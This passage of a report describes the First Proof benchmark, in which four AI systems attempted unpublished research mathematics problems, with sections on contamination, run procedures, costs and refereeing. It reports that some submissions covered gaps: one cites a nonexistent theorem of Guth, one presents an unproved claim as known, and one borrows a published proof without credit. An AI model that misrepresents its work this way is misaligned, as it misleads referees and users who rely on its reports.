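The hard step in his proof strategy is to find two straight segments, A and B, that cross the strip from edge to edge and whose images in space are perpendicular, lie in one plane and do not cross. This step uses the fact that the band does not pass through itself, along with a variant of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a result about continuous maps of spheres. The squeeze map also lengthens both segments.

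The easy step is plane geometry. The images of A and B form a letter T, with A as the crossbar and B as the upright below it, possibly with a gap between them. If A leans sideways by a distance t as it crosses the strip, its length is √(1 + t²). Cutting the band along A gives a trapezoid whose parallel sides have lengths β + t and β − t. Because of the twist, each of these sides becomes a curve in space that joins the two ends of the crossbar and passes through one end of the upright.

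Suppose the side of length β − t passes through the top of the upright. Its image is at least as long as the crossbar, which is longer than √(1 + t²). The image of the other side has to go down to the foot of the upright, more than one unit below the crossbar, and come back up, a trip of more than √(5 + t²). The squeeze map shortens the edges of the strip, so the original sides are longer still:

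β − t > √(1 + t²) and β + t > √(5 + t²)

Therefore β is greater than both t + √(1 + t²) and √(5 + t²) − t. As t increases, the first expression rises and the second falls. Both equal √3 at t = 1/√3, so β > √3 whatever the lean. If the side of length β + t passes through the top instead, the same calculation works with −t in place of t.

For real paper, the segments and edges keep their exact lengths. A squeeze map lengthens the segments and shortens the edges, and both changes strengthen the inequalities. Someone with Schwartz's paper can therefore reuse the comparison almost unchanged, although the topological step takes more care.

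Three systems made the translation and passed. ProofCouncil's submission, 2A, follows the published paper line by line in places. It uses Schwartz's terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but never cites him. The submission from UCLA, 2B, uses the same labels and cites two older authors on Möbius bands but not Schwartz. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's submission, 2C, cites him, but only as background to another part of the problem. A system that rediscovered the argument would be unlikely to choose the same labels. It is unclear whether the models remembered the paper from training or found it during the run.

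Schwartz had reformulated the problem so that a system could not solve it just by citing his theorem. Princeton's Momus applied the theorem directly to squeeze maps in 2D, and the referees rejected the submission. The reformulation did not stop a system from adapting the theorem's proof.

The problem also requires a construction showing that ratios just above √3 are possible, and this part of 2A has a better claim to originality. Schwartz perturbs a known triangular band, whereas ProofCouncil built a band from six triangles. This surprised the referees and impressed them once they had worked out the notation. The submission therefore contains both an uncredited translation and what looks like a new construction.

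Schwartz had worked on the original conjecture off and on for about four years, but he expected a good student who knew its proof to need far less time for the new problem. The three systems could also draw on that proof, so their success should be compared with the student's task rather than Schwartz's four years of work.

### Problem 1 and a technique the contributors did not use

Problem 1 is to determine whether all the symmetries of a structure can be computable when no single finite set of its elements is enough to define them. Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński built an example from the additive group of the rational numbers. They considered the proof novel because it avoids the usual diagonal methods of building a structure in stages and ruling out one possible definition at each.

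Submissions 1B and 1C reached the right answer by an argument that the referees recognised as similar to a technique in Turetsky's paper *Coding in the Automorphism Group of a Computably Categorical Structure*, which neither submission cites. One referee thought it reasonably likely that the systems had known of this work, partly because the problem shares keywords with the paper's title. This is weaker evidence than the copied labels in Problem 2, and the referee said only that if the system was aware of Turetsky's work, failing to acknowledge it was a serious fault.

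One referee thought that recent papers by Turetsky and his collaborators would have cut the work from several days to a few hours. The contributors seem to have judged how far the problem was from the literature by their own solution, although there was a shorter route through published work. The April tests did not reveal that route, or at least did not lead the organisers to drop the problem.

Submission 1A's ideas were very similar to those of the unpublished human proof, and on Problem 6 ChatGPT 5.5 Pro followed the same general strategy as the unpublished solution. These similarities are the most obvious reason to suspect a leak, but two people often find the same natural argument independently, and Slaman and Kalociński describe the verification of their example as elementary once one has the pattern. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was the main model behind 1A, 1B and 1C. If it had memorised the human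 proof of Problem 1, one would expect 1B and 1C to resemble that proof as well.

### Submission 5A

Problem 5 produced the best evidence that a system could do more than adapt a published proof. The task is to decide whether a heat equation with random noise and an infinitely sharp push at zero has at most one long-run equilibrium. In their pre-registered statement, the contributors explained that the push was too irregular for several classical methods, including a coupling argument based on Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with a simpler one. An earlier paper had shown that an equilibrium exists but described one standard route to uniqueness as out of reach.

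The contributors proved uniqueness with "asymptotic" versions of the classical methods, whose conditions need to hold only in the long run. They also needed estimates from a stochastic sewing lemma, which constructs a random quantity from approximations over short time intervals.

ProofCouncil also used a sewing lemma, but used it to show that the push has only a small cumulative effect. It then used a Girsanov bound to compare the full equation with the one without the push. At any positive time, an event that has probability zero in the simpler equation's equilibrium also has probability zero for the full equation. This intermediate result holds at finite times and is somewhat stronger than the asymptotic property in the human proof. Uniqueness follows from it by a classical argument. ProofCouncil's method is closely related to one that the contributors had set aside.

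All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, and the editors called it correct and novel. The other three systems failed on the problem, including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, which misquoted a theorem by claiming that its conclusion holds everywhere rather than *almost* everywhere. Their failure is also weak evidence that the model had not seen the answer.

### Absent answers, absent methods and new proofs

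These cases separate three claims that the word "unpublished" can run together.

For all ten problems, the rules support the claim that the answer was not in the data, provided that the contributors told the truth and nobody else had published a proof.

No rule ensured that the method used in a solution was absent from the training data. The method for the lower bound in Problem 2 was in that data, and the methods in submissions 1B and 1C may well have been too.

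Only a specialist can judge whether a proof is new. A proof that differs from the contributor's may not be new, since its argument might come from a third source. A new proof also doesn't need new tools. The sewing lemma and Girsanov's theorem were both in the literature, but mathematicians often prove new results by combining old ones.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, discusses a 2026 lecture in which Terence Tao described a similar spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. Adamczewski and Bloom add that a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed may solve even a famous open problem. Experts can also need time, they write, to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work, and the referees of the second batch had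 two days.

Several other submissions fall in between. For Problem 9, three systems found correct descriptions of the coefficients, all different from one another and from the human one, but 9C clearly relied on earlier work by John Lentfer, one of the contributors, without citing it at that point. For Problem 3, ProofCouncil proved the inequality for a family of probabilities, p = 2/k with k at least 6, that appears to be new. Its main tool was, after a trivial rescaling, a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. The system did not identify it as such, so it missed the published theorem behind the contributors' own partial answer despite having access to the literature.

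In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams said it was unclear whether the unsolved problems were harder, but that they "tended to just be further away" from the literature, in subject matter or in proof ideas. Guth's Problem 4, on which no system passed, fits this pattern. ProofCouncil found some of the ideas in his solution but not the most novel one.

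Problem 10 fits this pattern less well. Its contributors describe their proof as an analogue, for operator algebras, of a 2024 argument about groups. This appears to be the same relation to published work as in Problem 2, yet all four systems failed on Problem 10. The contributors had warned that adapting the argument was difficult, because not every argument about groups works for operator algebras. A published argument therefore seems to help most when it is easy to adapt. However, ten problems, three of them unsolved, are too few to show whether the systems failed because a problem was far from the literature or because it was hard.

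### What the selection did to the score

Slightly weaker models had attempted all ten problems and solved none, so the score does not estimate the success rate on a typical lemma. It is less clear whether the score is higher or lower than that rate, and by how much.

By a rough calculation, the April tests themselves probably changed the score very little. Seven of the final ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system, a rate of 70%. If the June systems would have solved both discarded candidates, and the other 18 at that same rate, the combined rate would have been about 73%.

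The organisers had already made a larger selection when they asked for problems that need a nonstandard insight. Many lemmas in ordinary papers need no such insight, so the systems would presumably have done better on them. But the organisers also required a precise statement and a human proof of at most eight pages, and much research has neither. The score therefore probably understates how well the systems would do on routine lemmas and overstates how well they would do on research problems in general.

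When the weaker models that First Proof used in April failed to solve a problem, this also showed only that the problem was not easy for those models in a few short runs. Stump and colleagues measured how often later attempts succeed after such failures, using their 100 questions, which ask for a definite answer such as a number or a formula, not a proof. In May, ten models tried each question once, and 41 questions remained unsolved. Then GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, all of which First Proof had used in April, made 20 attempts each, which left 16. After three attempts each by GPT-5.5 Pro and Google's Deep Think, only two remained. Thus 39 of the 41 questions were solved within three weeks, partly through more attempts by the same models. The conditions were not constant, since GPT-5.5 Pro could search the web and run code.

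Random sampling avoids this kind of selection. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), Jenne, Brown and colleagues drew 200 conjectures at random from recent preprints and gave them to later OpenAI models, which produced 55 candidate proofs and 70 candidate counterexamples. Other runs of the same models accepted 84% of these. But no expert checked them, and many of the counterexamples exploited a missing assumption that whoever posed the conjecture had probably taken for granted. First Proof used a small, hand-picked set, but specialists could read every answer.

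### Other ways to avoid contamination

FrontierMath and IMProofBench, another test of research-level proofs, keep their problems secret, which lets their makers reuse the problems but prevents outsiders from checking them. According to Stump and colleagues, Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. A month later it had revised 135 of 350 and removed 12 more. FrontierMath's secrecy is also only partial, since OpenAI has access to some of its problems and solutions.

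Benchmarks can draw a steady supply of questions from new preprints, but some results in those preprints may already be known. Jenne and colleagues report that the makers of one such benchmark, arXivMath, reviewed 20 of their questions and found 30% potentially answerable from earlier work that the papers cited. Jenne and colleagues twice filtered settled conjectures out of their own sample and still found some that a revision or a later preprint had resolved. These included nine of the conjectures that the models proved, though in three of those cases the model also gave an argument of its own. First Proof's contributors knew their fields and were probably better than a program at filtering out known results, but Problem 1 shows that they were not perfect.

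The Leipzig group adopted the opposite rule, barring questions that rely on unpublished work so that a model would not fail just because it had never seen the source. Many contributors would have preferred to use their current research. The best single-run score rose from 44 in May to 91 in September, when the run included web search and code. The group concluded that exercises drawn from public research no longer test the best models.

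Adamczewski and Bloom use 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős, so there is no existing proof to copy. A computer checks the answers, but when a system fails, the problem may be one that no one can solve. Adamczewski and Bloom credit First Proof with guaranteeing that every problem is solvable, which is true of all but Problem 3.

### Why the ten problems cannot serve again

On 10 June First Proof published the problems, the human solutions, the AI submissions and the referee reports. This ended the secrecy on which the argument depends. The organisers had accepted this tradeoff from the start. When they launched the first batch, they noted that questions cannot be reused once they are public, but that everyone can then examine them.

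Researchers continued to use the problems after the June grading. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, report that a new UCLA harness, Ansatz, passed all ten by their own criterion. A model judged nine of the proofs complete, and a partial answer to Problem 3 counted as the tenth pass. They caution that such judgements differ from expert validation. Even with expert grading, the result would not be comparable with the June scores, because some of the same researchers had built UCLA's June entry and by then anyone could read what the referees had found wrong with it. What a team learns from old problems can influence the design of a harness even if no proof enters a model's training text.

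A clean rerun would need a model whose training data ended before 10 June, running without web access. Epoch AI plans for this difficulty in its own benchmarks. Its *FrontierMath Erdős* page recommends excluding problems resolved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. Epoch AI also has a separate collection of open problems and retires each one once someone solves it, according to *About FrontierMath*.

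First Proof needs new problems for every round, but Abouzaid and colleagues estimated in February that a typical mathematician might pose and solve only a few suitable ones a year. The third batch used ten new problems and a different scoring scheme, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling its results with those of the second.

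## How the AI systems were run, 28 May to 1 June 2026

First Proof ran the four AI systems on the ten problems between 28 May and 1 June. Interested teams had until 14 April to get in touch, and Abouzaid and colleagues then chose the entrants after discussions with the teams and on the basis of five conditions:

1. The system had to be code that calls publicly available models through an API, the interface by which one program uses another. Any member of the public had to be able to use those models on 28 May.
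2. It had to take in the ten problems as source files in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematicians, attempt them in one shot and return its answers within 24 hours.
3. It had to log its input, output and reasoning tokens. Tokens are the word fragments in which companies measure and bill the text that a model takes in and produces.
4. First Proof had to be free to publish all the output, logs and code on 10 June.
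5. The system had to perform about as well as the best public models of May 2026 did in one shot.

A single prompt sent to a public model satisfied the first condition, so ChatGPT 5.5 Pro could enter without a harness. The organisers set no limit on tokens, so teams could spend as much as they liked within the 24 hours. The most expensive system cost 41 times as much as the cheapest.

The fifth condition presumably spared the referees from reading hopeless proofs, but Abouzaid and colleagues give no threshold for it. The organisers judged that Princeton's Momus met the condition, but it then passed only one problem, although technical faults affected its run.

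### The test procedure

Each team had to deliver a complete program that would run unattended on ordinary cloud computers. First Proof owned the Amazon Web Services account, the input data and the script that managed each run. The procedure had five steps:

1. First Proof started a fresh virtual machine with eight virtual processors, 64 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk space. This modest machine was enough because the language models ran on their providers' computers.
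2. It copied the team's code onto the machine, along with a file containing the ten problems. Every system received the same file.
3. It built and started a Docker container, a package that holds a program together with the other software it needs.
4. The program read the problems, called its models over the internet and wrote its answers to a designated folder.
5. When the program finished, or after 24 hours, First Proof collected the answers and logs and shut the machine down for good.

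The answers had to be ten separate LaTeX documents of at most 12 pages each, compared with eight for the human proofs. They were supposed to compile without changes on Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor, but the organisers tried to repair minor formatting errors.

According to Moskowitz, the people running the tests knew the systems only as A, B, C and D. A script handles every system the same way, so hiding the names mattered mainly for decisions people made, such as whether to repair a file or repeat a failed call.

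### Why human help was nearly impossible

In February, OpenAI's staff had steered their model and kept incomplete records, so nobody outside the company could tell how much the staff had contributed. OpenAI wrote at the time that it looked forward to discussing a more rigorous experiment with the organisers.

The June procedure prevented teams from guiding their systems during a run. The teams handed over their programs without having seen the problems. Once a run had started, the machine accepted incoming connections only from First Proof's operator, so a team could not log in and suggest that its system retry a promising strategy. First Proof published the code and logs with the results, so readers can check them.

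The organisers call autonomy "near-guaranteed", a reasonable qualification because the machines could still make outgoing connections. A program that could call a model could also send a problem to a person. Anyone who read the published code could discover this, but outsiders cannot check what happens inside a provider's computers, and three of the four systems relied on OpenAI's. To cheat there, OpenAI would have had to interfere with its own commercial service during the test, and nothing suggests that it did.

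This guarantee covers only the run. The teams had already put a good deal of human experience into their programs. The ETH Zurich and Aarhus team, for example, tried theirs on 33 other problems and adjusted the prompts. Such preparation is legitimate because it cannot include hints about problems the team has never seen.

### How ProofCouncil drafts and checks a proof

ProofCouncil (System A) uses ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in two main roles, which Schmitt and colleagues call the author and the critic. The author writes a proof, the critic looks for errors and gaps, and the author revises. Both can run code.

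The author keeps three files: the proof, a bibliography and a notebook of ideas, partial results and failed attempts. The notebook lets it resume work in a later round without repeating a dead end. In any round, the author can also request two kinds of help:

- A council of three models answers a specific question. Its members are Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and another copy of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and none of them sees the others' replies.
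- A compute agent, running on GPT-5.5, carries out calculations with specialised algebra software.

The critic normally keeps the whole conversation, so it can check whether the author has dealt with earlier complaints. But a critic that has followed an argument through several drafts may accept it too readily, so the program replaces the critic with a fresh copy every three rounds. The program also calls a fresh critic whenever the current one accepts a proof. For the program to treat the problem as solved, this second critic has to agree, and the author must have declared the proof ready. Otherwise the loop continues until it reaches a limit on rounds, money or time.

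The second opinion proved useful on Problem 10, where fresh critics rejected all seven intermediate versions that the regular critic had accepted. The referees later judged that the final version needed major revisions, so the fresh critics had been right to reject the earlier ones.

A critic also accepted a proof of Problem 8 that depended on an unsupported claim, and the referees rejected it. On Problem 3, the critic rejected every version, yet the answer ProofCouncil eventually submitted passed with minor revisions. When Schmitt and colleagues later gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro the faulty proof of Problem 8 by itself, the model partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. Repeated criticism by the same model therefore does not remove an error if the model underestimates how serious it is.

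The critic is even less useful when the author has misread the question, because it works from the same reading. In the team's earlier trials, the mathematicians who had supplied the problems reviewed 21 of the answers. They judged five to be complete solutions and two to be promising. Two others correctly solved an easier problem than the one intended, which had also been a common failing in February.

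Among the extra helpers in the June run, Claude suggested a correct direction on Problem 3, and the compute agent found counterexamples to several claims in the drafts before the author could build on them. It was less help when the author needed a new strategy. In the earlier trials, ProofCouncil often kept trying to patch one gap without making real progress. Schmitt and colleagues suggest running several author-critic pairs in parallel, which would add to the cost of an already expensive system.

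### The UCLA harness

The UCLA Moonshot Harness (System B) also used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its base model. Abouzaid and colleagues list its 14 developers and link to its source code but do not describe its procedure.

The token counts are consistent with the repeated drafting and checking typical of a harness. System B generated 20 million tokens of output and reasoning, about 43 times as many as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did with one prompt per problem. It also took in 39 million tokens. The problem statements are short, so most of this input was presumably earlier drafts, comments on them and retrieved papers.

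The developers include six professors who won a $250,000 grant in April for a larger, six-month project. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientists, Mathematician Terence Tao Awarded Laude Moonshots Grant* (2026) describes a planned system in which a model freely generates ideas about patterns and open questions and a separate layer verifies them, with formal proof systems that let a computer check the logic. The June harness may not have worked this way. Its answers to First Proof were ordinary written proofs for human referees.

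Two other 2026 papers used ideas from the harness in their work with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, He and Sahai (2026), in *Refuting a Conjecture of Umans and Wang on Arithmetic-Progression Divisor Covers*, disproved a conjecture about evenly spaced sequences that contain a multiple of every whole number up to a given size. OpenAI's coding agent Codex found the proof using the model and a prompting strategy that borrowed several ideas from the harness. *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (2026), a cryptography paper, credits the harness with some of the ideas behind its use of the model. He and Sahai had both worked on the harness, so their paper is not evidence that outsiders have adopted it. Neither paper measures how much the borrowed ideas helped.

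### One prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro

System C was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI supplied the prompt, and First Proof used it unchanged for all ten problems. The prompt required a complete and rigorous proof, organised into lemmas and theorems, with a proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement. The model was to work very hard and "not return until a complete proof is achieved". The output had to be a LaTeX document that met the usual standards of mathematical scholarship.

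This prompt does not offer the option of returning a partial result, which may have encouraged the model to cover up gaps. System C deduced its answer to Problem 4 from a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth. The paper contains no such theorem, and the supposed theorem is essentially equivalent to the one Guth had asked for. ProofCouncil, whose author model has to declare whether its proof is ready, made clear on the same problem that it had not proved the main result. An honest partial answer saves a referee the work of finding the gap. The difference between the prompts is only one possible explanation for why the two systems behaved differently.

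System C had no external harness, but it may still have combined several models or attempts. Scientific American describes ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as several models combined in an opaque framework. Comparing System C with Systems A and B therefore measures what a university team's visible program added to whatever OpenAI had already built in.

### Momus

Sanjeev Arora and Liam Fowl of Princeton developed Momus (System D) using a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Momus generated 78 million tokens of output and reasoning, more than the other three systems combined. No entrant used Gemini 3.1 Pro with a single prompt, so the test has no baseline for judging how much Momus improved on its model. The organisers' short runs in April are the nearest substitute.

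### What the runs cost

Abouzaid and colleagues published the cost of every answer. The table shows two examples, Problem 7, which all four systems solved, and Problem 4, which none solved.

| System | Total cost | Running time | Problem 7 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ProofCouncil | $3,186, without Problem 6 | 22.9 hours | $44 | $951 |
| B, UCLA Moonshot Harness | $4,799 | 23.1 hours | $480 | $208 |
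| C, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | $117 | 5.8 hours, without Problem 6 | $13 | $10 |
| D, Momus | $1,014, imputed | 7.8 hours | $115 | $79 |

The four attempts at Problem 4 cost $1,248 and produced no passing proof. Abouzaid told Scientific American that some wrong answers had cost almost $1,000, which fits ProofCouncil's $951. The cloud machines added less than $35 for all the runs.

The cost figures for Systems A, B and C are the amounts the providers billed. Momus logged only its token counts, so the organisers calculated its cost from Google's list prices of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Its 36.94 million input tokens came to about $74, and its 78.35 million output tokens to about $940.

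The running times are not all comparable. The three harnesses worked on their problems concurrently, and their times are the total from start to finish. System C's 5.8 hours is the sum of the times for nine separate answers, an average of about 39 minutes each. It would have finished much sooner if its queries had also run concurrently.

ProofCouncil's cost per problem varied with how soon its critics accepted the proof. It spent less than $100 on each of Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, and all four answers passed. It spent more than $300 on each of the other five it completed, and only two of those passed. A low cost may be a sign that a proof is sound, though nine problems are too few to rely on. System B's costs give no such sign, since its failed answer to Problem 4 was one of its cheapest.

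The organisers concluded that a university team can design a harness that improves on its base model, at substantial cost. ProofCouncil's results support this, since it passed six of the nine problems it completed, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone passed four of those nine. ProofCouncil cost about $3,080 more, or $1,540 per additional pass. The UCLA harness is weaker evidence, because it passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone and cost 41 times as much.

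ProofCouncil's advantage may not be due to its design. For the price of its run, First Proof could have sent the single prompt to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro about 30 times for each problem. Some of those attempts might have succeeded on the two problems where its single attempt failed, although someone or something would have had to pick out the good proofs. Each system also ran only once, so a difference of two problems could partly be luck.

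### The failed calls

While ProofCouncil was working on Problem 6, OpenAI's API returned a series of server errors. The errors continued for longer than the harness allowed, and the harness never recovered, so the referees received 39 proofs instead of 40.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's own answer to Problem 6 came from a retry. Abouzaid and colleagues mention this only in a footnote about running times and do not explain why the retry was needed. Presumably the first attempt produced no usable answer. The referees rated the retry's answer essentially flawless.

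On this record, First Proof treated the two failures differently, and there is a case for doing so. The rules required each team to submit a complete pipeline that needed no intervention, and a harness is supposed to handle errors from a provider. The ProofCouncil team had chosen how long its program would wait. System C consisted of a prompt and a setting, so someone at First Proof had to resend any call that failed.

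The case for giving ProofCouncil a retry seems stronger. OpenAI's service had caused its failure, and a new run would not have given it a second chance at the mathematics, because it had never returned an answer. There was also time, since the tests ended on 1 June and the refereeing began on 4 June. OpenAI got a retry for its own entry, but ProofCouncil did not get one. Nothing suggests that the organisers meant to favour OpenAI, but a rule for provider errors, fixed in advance, would have settled the matter. The editors thought it plausible that, without the failure, ProofCouncil would have passed Problem 6, raising its total from six to seven.

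The Momus team reported that at least four calls showed signs of a timeout or a race condition, an error that occurs when parallel processes finish in an unexpected order. In some outputs, the program that coordinates the calls had inserted statements headed "Disclaimer". The organisers do not identify the affected problems, so we cannot tell how many of Momus's nine rejections resulted from the fault. They report no rerun.

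### The systems left out

The first entry condition excluded the systems most likely to do well. Castelvecchi names two of them, Google's Aletheia and the full, unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Besides solving six of the February problems, Aletheia had scored about 91.9% on IMO-ProofBench, a test of olympiad-style proofs, according to InfoQ's *Google’s Aletheia Advances the State of the Art* (2026).

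Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who has run his own informal mathematics benchmarks, told Castelvecchi that he would have enjoyed seeing internal models from the three big laboratories, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is". His objection is fair, because the February results gave good reason to think unreleased systems could prove more than public ones.

Williams replied that a public service for mathematicians has to test models they can use. A score for Aletheia would not have helped a mathematician decide whether to pay for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Published results for public systems also let readers repeat a run or try the same program on their own problems.

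Transparency alone would not have required the exclusion. The organisers published the teams' code but had no access to the inner workings of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro or Gemini. A company could have given First Proof private access to an unreleased model, and the organisers could have run it with the same prompt, logged its output and reported the result separately. They would have had to trust the company about which model was answering, but this arrangement would have met Barreto's objection. The referees would have had more proofs to grade, and a product that nobody could buy would have received publicity.

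The distinction between public and unreleased models is also short-lived. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 9 July, according to He and Sahai's references, less than six weeks after the tests ended. The second batch's results therefore apply to the tools mathematicians had at the end of May, and some mathematicians had better ones by the middle of the summer.

The models were publicly available but not necessarily affordable. Abouzaid and colleagues describe them as available to mathematicians in principle, "given sufficient funding". ProofCouncil's run cost about $350 per problem. Abouzaid told Scientific American that he worries future grant proposals will include large budgets for buying tokens from technology companies.

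## How the anonymous referees judged the proofs, 4 to 8 June 2026

After the test runs, First Proof had 39 proofs of up to 12 pages each. On 4 and 5 June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications to referee them, much as they would referee papers for a journal. The four editors then read the reports and issued one verdict on each proof. They published the verdicts and the reports on 10 June.

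### Who the referees were and what they knew

Abouzaid and colleagues asked each problem's contributors to suggest mathematicians who knew the field well enough to grade the answers. After several rounds of invitations, three had agreed to referee each problem. The editors gave the submissions random animal names, such as Ocelot, Badger and Marmot, and assigned two or three referees to each, depending on how intricate the proof looked. They relied partly on quick opinions from the contributors, who must have seen at least some of the AI proofs.

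Three referees shared the answers to each problem, and each answer received two or three reports. Each referee therefore read most or all of the answers to a problem, and wrote about three or four reports on average.

| Group | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| People running the tests | The letters A to D | Which system each letter stood for, according to Moskowitz |
| Referees | The animal names, the other referees at the meeting and, on several problems at least, the human solution | Which system had written which proof |
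| Editors | The systems behind the animal names, and the referees | Nothing that bears on the grading |
| The public, from 10 June | The systems, the verdicts and the referee reports | The referees' names |

Abouzaid and colleagues call this "double blind", the journals' term for a review in which authors and referees do not know each other's names. The accounts differ on how much the organisers knew. Moskowitz writes that the testers did not know which system they were running, while Abouzaid and colleagues write that the editors could see which system had produced each proof. Both can be true if the testers and the editors were different people. But someone at First Proof must have known what System C was, because OpenAI had supplied its prompt.

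The editors knew which system had produced each proof when they assigned referees, explained the grades and issued the verdicts. OpenAI was also one of their donors. Readers can check the verdicts against the published referee reports. Wherever the editors' summaries include a unanimous recommendation from the referees, the verdict matches it.

The animal names also did not hide a system's writing style. Three of the four systems used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as their base model, and Princeton's Momus used Gemini. Referees complained about strange adverbs in two of Momus's answers, such as "it structurally mandates" in 7D. A referee who had used both ChatGPT and Gemini might have guessed which answer came from Gemini.

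The organisers kept photographers out of the meeting and have not released the referees' names. Gilbert describes a similar concern among the mathematicians who prepared the problems in April, who did not want to be smeared on social media. Anonymity protects referees from pressure, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a referee had ties to an entrant. Contributors could not be employed by AI companies from March to September, but Abouzaid and colleagues describe no such rule for referees.

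### The four grades

The editors asked the referees to weigh correctness most heavily. The referees also commented on whether a proof contained new ideas, how well it was written and whether it credited earlier work. Each referee then recommended one of four grades.

| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining disagreement is about style | 6C: complete and correct, though one referee called it "not well written" |
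| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 2B: one unclear step turned out to follow from a formula in linear algebra textbooks |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that takes significant work to repair | 10A: right approach, but two days to a week of an expert's time to fix |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 1D: an attempt to prove a false statement |

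The first two grades counted as a pass, so the boundary between minor and major revisions determined whether a proof passed. Some referees asked the editors where the boundaries between grades lay. For a proof with a mathematical error or gap, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge repairing it. The proof required minor revisions if the referee would be confident enough in the repair not to need to see it, and major revisions otherwise.

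In February, seven experts had agreed on the mathematics of one of Aletheia's proofs but disagreed about whether its missing details were minor. The editors' test would have given all seven the same question. The test still requires judgement, because some referees trust their colleagues' repairs more readily than others do. Scientific American describes the threshold as "somewhat murky" and reports that some answers were borderline.

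The boundary between the top two grades was even looser. One referee thought 1A was essentially flawless, and the other asked for minor revisions but said the concerns were essentially only about exposition. The editors chose minor revisions. But 6B received the top grade even though one referee found its arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that they were hard to check line by line. This inconsistency did not affect the number of passes.

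The editors also told the referees that a comprehensible and mathematically correct proof should get at least minor revisions, which counted as a pass, however bad its writing or citations. Poor citations could still keep such a proof from getting the top grade. At the April meeting, however, Gilbert had understood that "everything needs to be properly cited".

The minimum standard for passing makes a pass easier to interpret. First Proof set out to measure whether AI systems can prove research-level statements, and a score that also penalised bad prose would have partly measured writing ability. But a mathematician who wants to publish an AI's proof needs more than correctness, and several passing proofs were far from publishable.

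### Correct proofs that a journal would turn down

The referees of 7B, the UCLA harness's answer to Problem 7, agreed that its argument was correct but that it would not meet publication standards. It was the only submission they judged this way. The proof was far too long, and it cited a well-known textbook as if its author had discovered a standard theorem. It also used "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees assumed this referred to a condition in the problem statement, and on that reading the proof was correct. One referee thought 7B was the worst written of the four answers.

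The editors gave 7B minor revisions, as the floor required. Moskowitz calls this grade "publishable with minor revisions", but Abouzaid and colleagues write only "requires minor revisions". The difference matters for 7B, which passed even though none of its referees would have published it as it stood. Even this result required generosity from the referees, because the proof did not define its central term and was therefore barely comprehensible.

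Submission 2A, ProofCouncil's answer to the Möbius band problem, had a more serious fault. It borrowed from Richard Schwartz's published proof without crediting him. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper immediately for this. Both referees flagged the copying, but the new construction in the second half impressed them. The verdict was again minor revisions.

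On 2C, the referees discussed whether a false attribution should lower the grade. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had credited Michael Sadowsky with a smooth paper band. The direction of the surface varies continuously in Sadowsky's construction, but its curvature does not. Halpern and Weaver gave the first smooth example in 1977. The referees left the grade at minor revisions because anyone with their comments could correct the reference, a standard close to the editors' test for mathematical gaps.

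These verdicts are reasonable for someone who wants to know whether the statement is true, but much less reassuring for anyone who wants to put their name on the proof. Lauren Williams told Scientific American that if a human had left out so many citations, "one might call it plagiarism".

### Proofs with a missing step

ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8, 8A, depended on the claim that a certain formula describes a flag of valuated matroids. A valuated matroid is a matroid with numerical weights, and a flag is a chain of them, each nested in the next in a suitable sense. ProofCouncil presented the claim as known and cited two references, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The general fact is not in the literature.

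The referees thought the unproved claim in 8A was probably true. They spent a lot of time looking for a proof and found some promising ideas, but agreed that completing it would take substantial work. They debated whether 8A deserved major revisions or rejection, and the definitions of the two grades supported either choice. The gap would take significant work to fill, which suggests major revisions, but nobody knew how to fill it, so it was not clear that the strategy could be saved. The editors rejected 8A.

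The UCLA harness's answer to the same problem, 8B, also had major gaps, in two of its lemmas. Both referees recommended major revisions because its ideas made progress and an expert could potentially complete the proof with substantial effort.

All three referees of 10C, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the problem on operator algebras, called for major revisions. The overall strategy was coherent, but the two key technical lemmas had no valid proof. For the main technical result, the model cited a paper without indicating how to apply it. One referee placed the submission between major revisions and rejection, writing that the approach works but needs a significant amount of additional argument that is neither obvious nor routine.

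10C does not seem sharply different from 8C, the same model's answer to Problem 8. 8C also lacked the crucial step, which a vague paragraph attributed to standard arguments that were not sufficient. All the referees rejected 8C. Perhaps 10C's referees were more lenient because they knew that its approach could be completed. The editors' test covered only the boundary between minor and major revisions, so the referees had no comparable rule for choosing between major revisions and rejection. Both grades are failures, so this choice did not affect the score.

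### A pass for a partial answer

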